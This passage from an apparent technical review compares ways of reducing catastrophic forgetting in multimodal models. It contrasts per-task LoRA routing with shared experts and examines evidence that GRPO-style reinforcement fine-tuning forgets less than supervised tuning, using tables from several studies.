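If each task has its own frozen LoRA update, and the vision encoder and projector are also frozen, a perfect router would guarantee no forgetting. The shared-expert methods don't have this guarantee, and their low forgetting depends on how well they restrain later updates.

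### What grows as tasks accumulate

Storage is rarely an obstacle when there are only a few tasks. The fully separate version of HiDe-LLaVA needs 38.3 million parameters per task, about half a per cent of a seven-billion-parameter model. A hundred tasks would need 3.8 billion parameters, more than half the size of the model.

CRAM slows this growth by sizing each expert to its task. It trains a temporary LoRA update for the first 5% of the steps, discards the directions that are weak or that experts in the group already cover, and builds the new expert from the rest. After 16 tasks, CRAM had 89.5 million trainable parameters, compared with 195.4 million for a mixture of fixed-size experts. Several of those tasks were repeated or closely related, which favours a method that reuses old experts.

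Prompts are far smaller. Ten vectors of width 4,096 hold about 41,000 numbers. This limited capacity may be one reason ModalPrompt learned so little on UCIT.

Computation at test time depends on the routing. MR-LoRA runs the model twice for each question, although the first run produces only one letter. ModalPrompt always adds 30 prompt vectors to the input, however many tasks it has learned. Routing vectors require one extra multiplication of two vectors per task in each layer, which takes little compute, and then a single adapter. A mixture that uses all its experts for every token slows down with each expert added.

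Isolation has a clear advantage in training time, since each new task requires training only on its own data. For a sequence of four tasks, Mohta and colleagues found that joint training took 2.7 times as long as isolation.

### What separate parameters give up

Tasks with separate parameters cannot improve one another as freely as tasks that train together. Mohta and colleagues compared routing with joint training on InternVL2-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model. Joint training scored higher on judging whether an image supports a sentence (84.7 against 83.3) and on detecting hateful memes (78.3 against 76.8), and slightly higher on captioning. Routing scored higher on classifying film genres (67.4 against 65.4). On the two-billion-parameter version, joint training's lead on the first two tasks was about twice as large.

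Some skills carry over between tasks. When Tang and colleagues trained a model on VizWiz captions, its score on Flickr30k captions rose above that of the untuned model but stayed below that of a model trained on Flickr30k directly. A separate adapter for Flickr30k would have to learn the shared skills again. Methods such as ModalPrompt and CRAM therefore let new tasks use old parameters, though this makes choosing parameters at test time more complicated.

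The router may also need old data. MR-LoRA stores only 20 pairs per task, but these contain images and questions that a hospital may not be allowed to keep. HiDe-LLaVA stores only average features, and routing vectors need no old examples.

Some questions need two adapters at once. For example, a question about the wording of a road sign in a photograph taken from a car calls for both driving knowledge and text reading. MR-LoRA has to pick one adapter. Token-by-token routing and blending could in principle combine them, but standard benchmarks do not measure this because they draw each test question from a single task. *SAME* lists unclear task boundaries as a problem for future work.

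Other questions belong to none of the tasks. MR-LoRA's router prompt for the five domains lists five specialists and no option to use the untuned model. Mohta and colleagues apply only the highest-scoring adapter and give it a weight of 1, so an adapter is always active. Both systems can therefore alter abilities that no task was meant to change.

The harm from this varies by adapter. Mohta and colleagues tested each of their four adapters on three held-out benchmarks. The hateful-memes adapter lowered DocVQA from 89.7 to 84.0, but no other pairing of adapter and benchmark lost more than 1.2 points. With routing, scores stayed within half a point of the untuned model's or rose slightly. Sequential tuning, by contrast, lowered DocVQA to 74.3 and ChartQA from 72.6 to 48.5.

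Results elsewhere are less consistent. In the KeepLoRA experiments, ordinary LoRA tuning on UCIT lowered LLaVA's score by about eight points on tasks it had not yet trained on. *HiDe-LLaVA* leaves the preservation of original abilities to future work. After training on UCIT, the average on MMMU, the university-level test, rose from 33.8 to 36.4 with SAME and to 35.3 with CRAM. Part of that gain may come from practice with multiple-choice answers, which one of the UCIT tasks uses.

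One safeguard is to let the router select the untuned model when no adapter fits, which would fully preserve held-out abilities on inputs that are routed correctly. But the router would need to learn when to do this without examples of everything the original model can do, and whenever it selected the untuned model by mistake, the user would lose the benefit of tuning.

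## Does reinforcement learning forget less than supervised tuning?

The remedies described so far mostly keep the supervised loss and limit the forgetting it causes. Reinforcement fine-tuning replaces that loss. The model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Several studies since 2025 have found that this causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, even without replay or separate parameters. But the model often learns less, or needs far more computation to learn as much.

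### How GRPO updates a model

The algorithm in most of these studies is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question $x$, the current model samples a group of answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$ according to its own probabilities. Lai and colleagues used groups of eight. A program gives each answer a reward $r_i$, which in their experiments was 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the required format. GRPO then turns each reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

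$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Training changes the weights to increase

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_i\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The second penalises distance from a frozen reference model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength.

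Suppose all eight answers have the right format and two are correct. The two correct answers each get a reward of 1.0 and the other six each get 0.1, so the mean is 0.325 and the standard deviation is 0.39. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

If all eight answers earn the same reward, every $r_i$ equals $\bar r$ and every advantage is zero. (Programs add a tiny constant to $\sigma_r$ to avoid dividing by zero.) Only the KL penalty can then move the weights, whether the answers are all right or all wrong. This happens often. If the format is always right and each answer is correct with probability $p$, the chance of eight equal rewards is $p^8+(1-p)^8$. That is 66% for a question the model gets right 95% of the time, 92% for one it gets right 1% of the time, and under 1% for one it gets right half the time.

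Supervised tuning makes its largest updates on hard questions, where the model gives the reference answer little probability. GRPO usually makes no reward update on such questions, which avoids changing the old weights but also means the model learns nothing from them.

### Seven tasks in sequence

Lai and colleagues tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven question-answering tasks, in the order shown in the table below, which gives final scores. With GRPO, the model wrote out its reasoning before each answer. The joint average is recalculated because the published figure of 62.9 does not match the seven scores.

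| Task | Untuned | Joint supervised | Sequential supervised | GRPO | GRPO, no KL penalty | GRPO, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 90.5 | 95.2 | 76.1 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 94.7 |
| TextVQA | 62.8 | 69.9 | 55.8 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.7 |
| VizWiz | 45.5 | 64.5 | 46.8 | 51.8 | 51.6 | 63.8 |
| GQA | 47.2 | 63.4 | 58.5 | 65.9 | 65.9 | 65.9 |
| Geometry3K | 37.7 | 18.1 | 20.2 | 38.4 | 35.6 | 23.8 |
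| PathVQA | 21.8 | 61.6 | 62.2 | 41.3 | 40.9 | 38.2 |
| Super-CLEVR | 41.1 | 57.5 | 58.2 | 54.2 | 54.7 | 54.4 |
| Average | 49.5 | 61.5 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 59.4 |

Scores fell from each task's best by an average of 10.4 points under sequential supervised tuning and 2.3 points under GRPO. The difference was even larger on general benchmarks, where the models were prompted to reason.

| Benchmark | Untuned | Sequential supervised | Joint supervised | GRPO |
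|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 52.1 | 40.1 | 47.8 | 54.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.5 | 30.6 | 33.2 | 48.3 |
| POPE | 86.6 | 81.4 | 84.9 | 88.5 |

Joint supervised training lost 14.3 points on MMLU-Pro, nearly as much as sequential training, so task order explains little of that loss. A mismatch between training and test prompts doesn't explain it either. With prompts that ask for a direct answer, supervised tuning still lowered the MMLU-Pro score from 40.0 to 30.1, while GRPO raised it to 42.2.

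Forgetting varied among other reinforcement learning algorithms. RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group, had a forgetting score of −2.1. ReMax, which compares the reward of one sampled answer with that of the model's single most likely answer, had a score of −3.8 and lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro.

Lai and colleagues also compared GRPO with replay on three tasks, using a three-billion-parameter model. Adding 25% replay to supervised tuning reduced forgetting from −4.4 to −2.8 but slightly lowered the final average, from 70.5 to 69.9. GRPO had a final average of 74.4 and forgetting of −0.4. This is a weak test of replay because it covers only one replay setting on three tasks, and replay did much better in the robot experiments.

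Removing the KL penalty or the written reasoning hardly changed GRPO's final average, so neither seems necessary for retaining performance on the trained tasks. Reasoning still mattered for geometry, where the score fell to 23.8 without it. Training without the KL penalty was unstable on the last three tasks, and Lai and colleagues had to restart it from earlier checkpoints several times, so its average comes from the attempts that succeeded. That model's POPE score also fell from 86.6 to 74.2 when it was prompted to reason, meaning it reported objects in pictures less reliably.

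### Was the comparison fair?

GRPO learned less than supervised tuning on some tasks. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, it gained 19.5 points while supervised tuning gained 40.4. These questions need medical facts, and a model that never samples the right fact gets no reward. Adding each method's forgetting back to its final average gives a mean best score of 64.4 for supervised tuning and 62.3 for GRPO. The gap is small because GRPO learned some other tasks better. In the three-task experiment, GRPO reached 72.8 on TextVQA and supervised tuning reached 67.6. TextVQA was the last task, so no later training could cause the model to forget it.

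A bigger problem is that supervised tuning used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and GRPO used $10^{-6}$. Li and colleagues found that the same tenfold reduction removed most of the forgetting from supervised tuning on a smaller Qwen model. The batch sizes also differed, at 24 for supervised tuning and 512 for GRPO, so equal learning rates alone would not have made the runs equivalent. Each sequence was run only once.

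The two methods also trained on different kinds of answers. Supervised tuning used reference answers without reasoning, and the geometry score fell from 37.7 to 20.2. GRPO without reasoning led to a similar drop, so the supervised loss probably did not cause the decline.

As with the variants of LoRA, a fair comparison would try several settings for each method. It would also include supervised training on answers with reasoning, repeat the runs with different random seeds, and measure how much the models retain when they score equally on the new task.

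Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, came closest to this. They trained dozens of models with different settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning and retention that each method reached. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter robot model, on picking up a can in simulation. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, used only a reward for success, with no KL penalty.

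GRPO preserved more of the models' older abilities than supervised tuning did in all four cases when the two performed equally well on the new task. Scores on older benchmarks barely changed during GRPO training. Supervised tuning caused the most forgetting when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss of older skills. On chemistry and tool use, supervised models kept some of their older abilities until they approached their highest scores on the new task.

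This is good evidence that a poor choice of learning rate does not explain the whole advantage. But each model learned only one task, and none of the experiments used a model that answers questions about images. For large multimodal models, the evidence still comes mainly from comparisons at one or two learning rates.

### Robots that learn by trial and error

In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference in robot models. They used GRPO and LoRA to train OpenVLA-OFT, another seven-billion-parameter model, on five simulated tasks in turn. The robot received a reward only when it completed a task. Replacing reinforcement learning with supervised training on 432 demonstrations brought back severe forgetting.

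| Training on five spatial tasks | Final success | Forgetting | Success on untrained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9 | | 51.5 |
| GRPO with LoRA | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Supervised instead of GRPO | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| GRPO without LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |

The supervised model learned each task better at first. Its success rate just after learning averaged about 93%, compared with 81% for GRPO, if we add the points lost to forgetting back to the final scores. The supervised model then forgot almost everything except the latest task, including the skills it had before training.

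GRPO also forgot when Hu and colleagues removed LoRA and trained all the weights. They conclude that reinforcement learning is not enough by itself and that LoRA is also essential. However, they used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ in both cases, although full fine-tuning usually needs a much lower rate than LoRA. Adding the success lost to forgetting back to the final score gives only about 40% success just after learning, which is below the starting point, so the training itself had largely failed. A lower learning rate might have prevented this.

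Adding a classical remedy for forgetting to GRPO helped little. On the same five tasks, elastic weight consolidation ended at 66.1% and weight merging at 66.0%, because both restricted learning when there was almost no forgetting to prevent. Replay ended at 80.2%.

Hu and colleagues chose tasks that the model could already do some of the time. This suited reinforcement learning, because a robot that never succeeds receives no reward to learn from. They also let the model practise each task 10,240 times, which would be slow and expensive on a real robot.

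### Does GRPO forget less because it skips some questions?

Lai and colleagues attribute GRPO's low forgetting to selective updates. When a question is far too hard or already easy, the model's sampled answers usually all earn the same reward, so GRPO does not change the weights. Supervised tuning trains on every question, and in their view, its updates on questions the model cannot yet answer disturb old knowledge without teaching much.

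The paper's own filtering experiment raises doubts about this. Before each task, the training questions for which none of the model's sampled answers earned a reward were removed. This left between 37% and 81% of the data and cut training time by 44%. If the hardest questions caused most of the forgetting, removing them should have reduced it, but forgetting grew from −2.3 to −4.5 and the final average fell from 60.0 to 57.5.

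Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether GRPO forgets less because it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. They compared it with a simpler method that samples answers from the current model and trains only on the correct ones, and with two methods that use answers from an outside source, one of which includes wrong answers as negative examples. On the chemistry task, the model retained old skills well under both methods that used its own answers, but not under the two that used outside answers. The source of the answers mattered more than whether training included wrong ones.

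### Training on answers the model would give anyway

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, separated the effect of the training answers from that of the training algorithm. They cut photographs into nine pieces, shuffled them and asked Qwen2.5-VL to give the original position of each piece. The untuned model never solved a puzzle, but it could still learn through GRPO because the reward included partial credit for each correctly placed piece.

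They then tuned the original model on three sets of supervised answers: solutions without reasoning, solutions with reasoning written by GPT-4o, and correct answers with reasoning from the GRPO-trained model. The learning rate was $10^{-5}$ for all three supervised runs and $10^{-6}$ for GRPO. The table shows the results for the seven-billion-parameter model. RefCOCO tests whether a model can locate a described object.

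| Training | Puzzles solved | RefCOCO | DocVQA | MMMU | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 51.3 | |
| GRPO | 75 | 89.4 | 94.4 | 50.0 | 2,200 |
| Supervised, bare solutions | 80 | 32.9 | 67.1 | 22.4 | 4 |
| Supervised, GPT-4o reasoning | 78 | 52.5 | 92.1 | 46.1 | 11.5 |
| Supervised, GRPO model's answers | 81 | 81.4 | 93.5 | 48.8 | 8.3 |

All four methods learned the puzzles about equally well. Their scores differed by a few points, which could be chance with only 100 test puzzles. The supervised runs differed enormously in how much they forgot. Supervised training on answers from the GRPO-trained model prevented most of the forgetting, even though it used no rewards and updated the weights on every example. GRPO still retained more on RefCOCO, but the supervised run's learning rate was ten times higher, which may explain some of the difference.

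Some of the damage from tuning on bare solutions was output shift. The puzzles require a list of digits in brackets, and the tuned model often gave a similar list when RefCOCO required a labelled box.

The 8.3 hours exclude the time spent training the GRPO model that wrote the answers. To shorten that training, Zhang and colleagues stopped GRPO after 5,472 of its 27,360 steps, when the model still solved fewer than 5% of puzzles, and paired its reasoning with the correct solutions. A model trained on this mixture with supervised tuning learned the puzzles about as well as one trained on GPT-4o's reasoning, and retained old abilities much better. Reasoning from a model that could rarely solve the puzzles therefore worked, as long as it resembled what the original model might write.

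Their explanation is based on perplexity. The original model assigned a higher probability to the GRPO model's answers than to GPT-4o's, so training on them required less change. They also point to a symmetry. If $u$ is a training example and $v$ is an old answer, a small training step on $u$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the log-probability of $v$ by about

$$\Delta\log p_\theta(v)\approx\eta\,\nabla\log p_\theta(u)^\top\nabla\log p_\theta(v).$$

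Swapping $u$ and $v$ gives the same value, so if learning $v$ makes $u$ more likely, then learning $u$ should also make $v$ more likely. Zhang and colleagues argue that the original training made the GRPO answers likely because they are compatible with old knowledge, so training on them does that knowledge little harm. Their argument assumes that the relationship between examples stays about the same from the original training to the new task. A simpler explanation may be enough, namely that the updates are small when the model already expects most of the tokens in an answer.

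The effect also appeared in text-only models learning mathematics. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bare answers lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 90.1 to 21.8. When trained on answers from its GRPO version instead, the model scored 90.3 on GSM8K and 53.4 on the new problems, where the GRPO version scored 49.3. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that language models forget less when supervised training uses answers produced by reinforcement learning.

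### How far the model moves

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the original and tuned models, measured on questions from the new task. Many sets of answer probabilities can solve a task equally well. Reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model's, while supervised tuning moves the model towards whatever answers the dataset contains.

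Shenfeld and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network trained to classify handwritten digits as even or odd by outputting any digit of the same parity. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the network initially assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 to the labels 4, 8 and 9. Both 4 and 8 count as correct. Discarding 9 and rescaling the rest gives 4 a probability of 0.83 and 8 a probability of 0.17, with a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.6)\approx0.51$ from the original probabilities. Training the network always to answer 8 would give a divergence of $\log(1/0.1)\approx2.3$, although both solutions are perfectly accurate. The researchers prove that discarding wrong answers and rescaling gives the closest perfectly accurate solution. They also prove that, in a simplified setting, policy-gradient training, the family that includes GRPO, reaches the closest such solution.

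In the digit experiment, KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot of what it had learned earlier about pictures of clothing. The size of the weight changes explained at most 58%, even when weighted by Fisher information. When supervised tuning used the correct labels that required the smallest KL divergence, the network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning.

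KL divergence predicts forgetting less well in larger models. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit network, a figure the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeats, but 71% in the language models. *Retaining by Doing* found a correlation of only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. The theory also does not fully explain the experiments, because the proof concerns the divergence of the tuned model from the original, while the best predictor in the experiments was the divergence of the original from the tuned model.

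These explanations overlap, since training on answers the model was already likely to give also tends to keep the KL divergence small. The evidence is strongest for the role of the training answers, because Zhang and colleagues changed only those and kept the supervised method and learning rate the same. KL divergence is a useful warning sign that requires no old data, but Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge they do not know why a large shift on the new task should damage old abilities.

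### Eight stages in which supervised tuning finished ahead

Reinforcement learning did less well in *Taming the Implicit*, which used a longer sequence of tasks. Liu and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the five domains of MLLM-CL and then on its text-reading, mathematics and graphical-interface tasks, with 10,000 examples for each. The table includes their method, risk-aware policy optimisation (RAPO), and L2P, which trains prompt vectors and selects among them.

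| Method | Just after learning | End | Forgetting after mathematics | Forgetting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential supervised | 70.67 | 60.13 | −39.38 | −10.54 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 71.36 | 59.10 | −36.40 | −12.33 |
| L2P | 61.63 | 43.94 | −35.37 | −17.69 |
| ReMax | 64.66 | 53.04 | −11.66 | −12.74 |
| GRPO | 60.41 | 54.70 | −5.77 | −5.96 |
| RLOO | 61.21 | 56.11 | −3.52 | −6.53 |
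| RAPO | 60.05 | 59.38 | −0.63 | −1.32 |

On this sequence, GRPO forgot roughly half as much as supervised tuning, but ReMax forgot more than either. Supervised tuning still had the highest final average because it had learned about ten points more than GRPO. Its average over all stages was also higher, at 63.22 compared with 54.83 for GRPO.

The result depends on where the sequence stops. After the mathematics stage, supervised tuning had temporary losses that far outweighed its lead in learning, while GRPO never collapsed this way. The comparison may also be unfair in either direction, since the paper gives a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for the reinforcement methods and none for supervised tuning. Elastic weight consolidation learned slightly more than plain supervised tuning but also forgot more, so its penalty was probably too weak to have much effect.

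Models trained with GRPO forgot little when the tasks changed only in subject, but more once training moved to new abilities. Training on mathematics reduced performance most on remote sensing, the earlier task whose features were farthest from those of mathematics. Feature distance does not predict forgetting in general, however, since its correlation with forgetting across stages fell from 0.78 to 0.18 when this case was excluded.

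RAPO modifies RLOO by scaling down the update for a question when the advantages within its group vary widely, or when large advantages coincide with uncertain token probabilities. It also draws most of each batch from questions it rates as low-risk. Compared with RLOO, it reduced forgetting by 80% and scored only 1.2 points lower just after learning. When rewards depend only on whether answers are right or wrong, the advantages in RLOO vary most when about half the answers are correct. RAPO therefore makes smaller updates on questions from which the model could learn a lot, which may be one reason it still learned less than supervised tuning.

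### Rewarding answers that stay close to the old model

In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose an unrelated method with almost the same name. Their RaPO (retention-aware policy optimisation) gives a higher reward to answers that were also likely under the previous version of the model. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B on new image classes in ten stages, with five examples of each class.

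For an answer $y$ with $m$ tokens, RaPO measures drift from the previous model and adds a bonus to the task reward:

$$D(y)=\max\!\left(\frac1m\sum_{s=1}^{m}\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_s\mid x,y_{<s})}{p_{\text{old}}(y_s\mid x,y_{<s})},\;0\right),\qquad r_{\text{total}}=r_{\text{task}}+0.5\,e^{-20D(y)}.$$

Here $y_s$ is token $s$ and $y_{<s}$ are the tokens before it. If two correct answers each have a task reward of 1 and drifts of 0.01 and 0.10, their total rewards are 1.41 and 1.07, whereas plain GRPO would reward them equally. RaPO also replaces the standard deviation in GRPO's advantage formula with a running average that carries over between tasks, which prevents sudden changes in update size when a new task begins.

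The table shows results on ImageNet-R and on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong. Lower forgetting is better.

| Method | ImageNet-R, end | Forgetting | ImageNet-A, end | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 64.5 | 39.8 | 28.2 | 66.9 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 69.8 | 26.8 | 23.0 | 68.5 |
| GRPO | 74.7 | 20.0 | 37.4 | 28.9 |
| RaPO | 85.9 | 4.7 | 44.6 | 20.2 |
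| Joint training with GRPO | 91.5 | | 69.8 | |

GRPO forgot far less than supervised tuning but still lost 20 points or more. On ImageNet-A, adding back the points lost to forgetting gives average best scores of roughly 88 for supervised tuning and 63 for both GRPO and RaPO. The supervised figure overstates how much the model learned, since joint supervised training on all the classes reached only 67.6. A model that answers almost entirely with the newest labels will do well on the newest task even if it can't tell the new classes from the older ones.

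To test whether drift causes forgetting, Lou and colleagues changed the rewards in groups where every answer was correct. Rewarding only the low-drift answers reduced forgetting, and rewarding only the high-drift ones increased it. This is strong evidence that the direction of these updates matters. It is weaker evidence for their claim that plain GRPO forgets because it ignores drift, since plain GRPO makes no reward update when every answer is correct, while the low-drift version added updates that pulled the model back towards its previous behaviour. The low-drift version also forgot less while updating on more questions, which counts against selective updates being the main protection against forgetting.

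Reinforcement learning had a much smaller advantage when the classes stayed the same and only the image style changed. On DomainNet, which includes photographs, sketches and paintings, forgetting was 1.3 points for supervised tuning, 0.3 for GRPO and 0.2 for RaPO. In a similar test of object detection, supervised tuning caused slightly less forgetting than either reinforcement learning method, but RaPO had the highest final score, 37.2, compared with 34.6 for both GRPO and supervised tuning.
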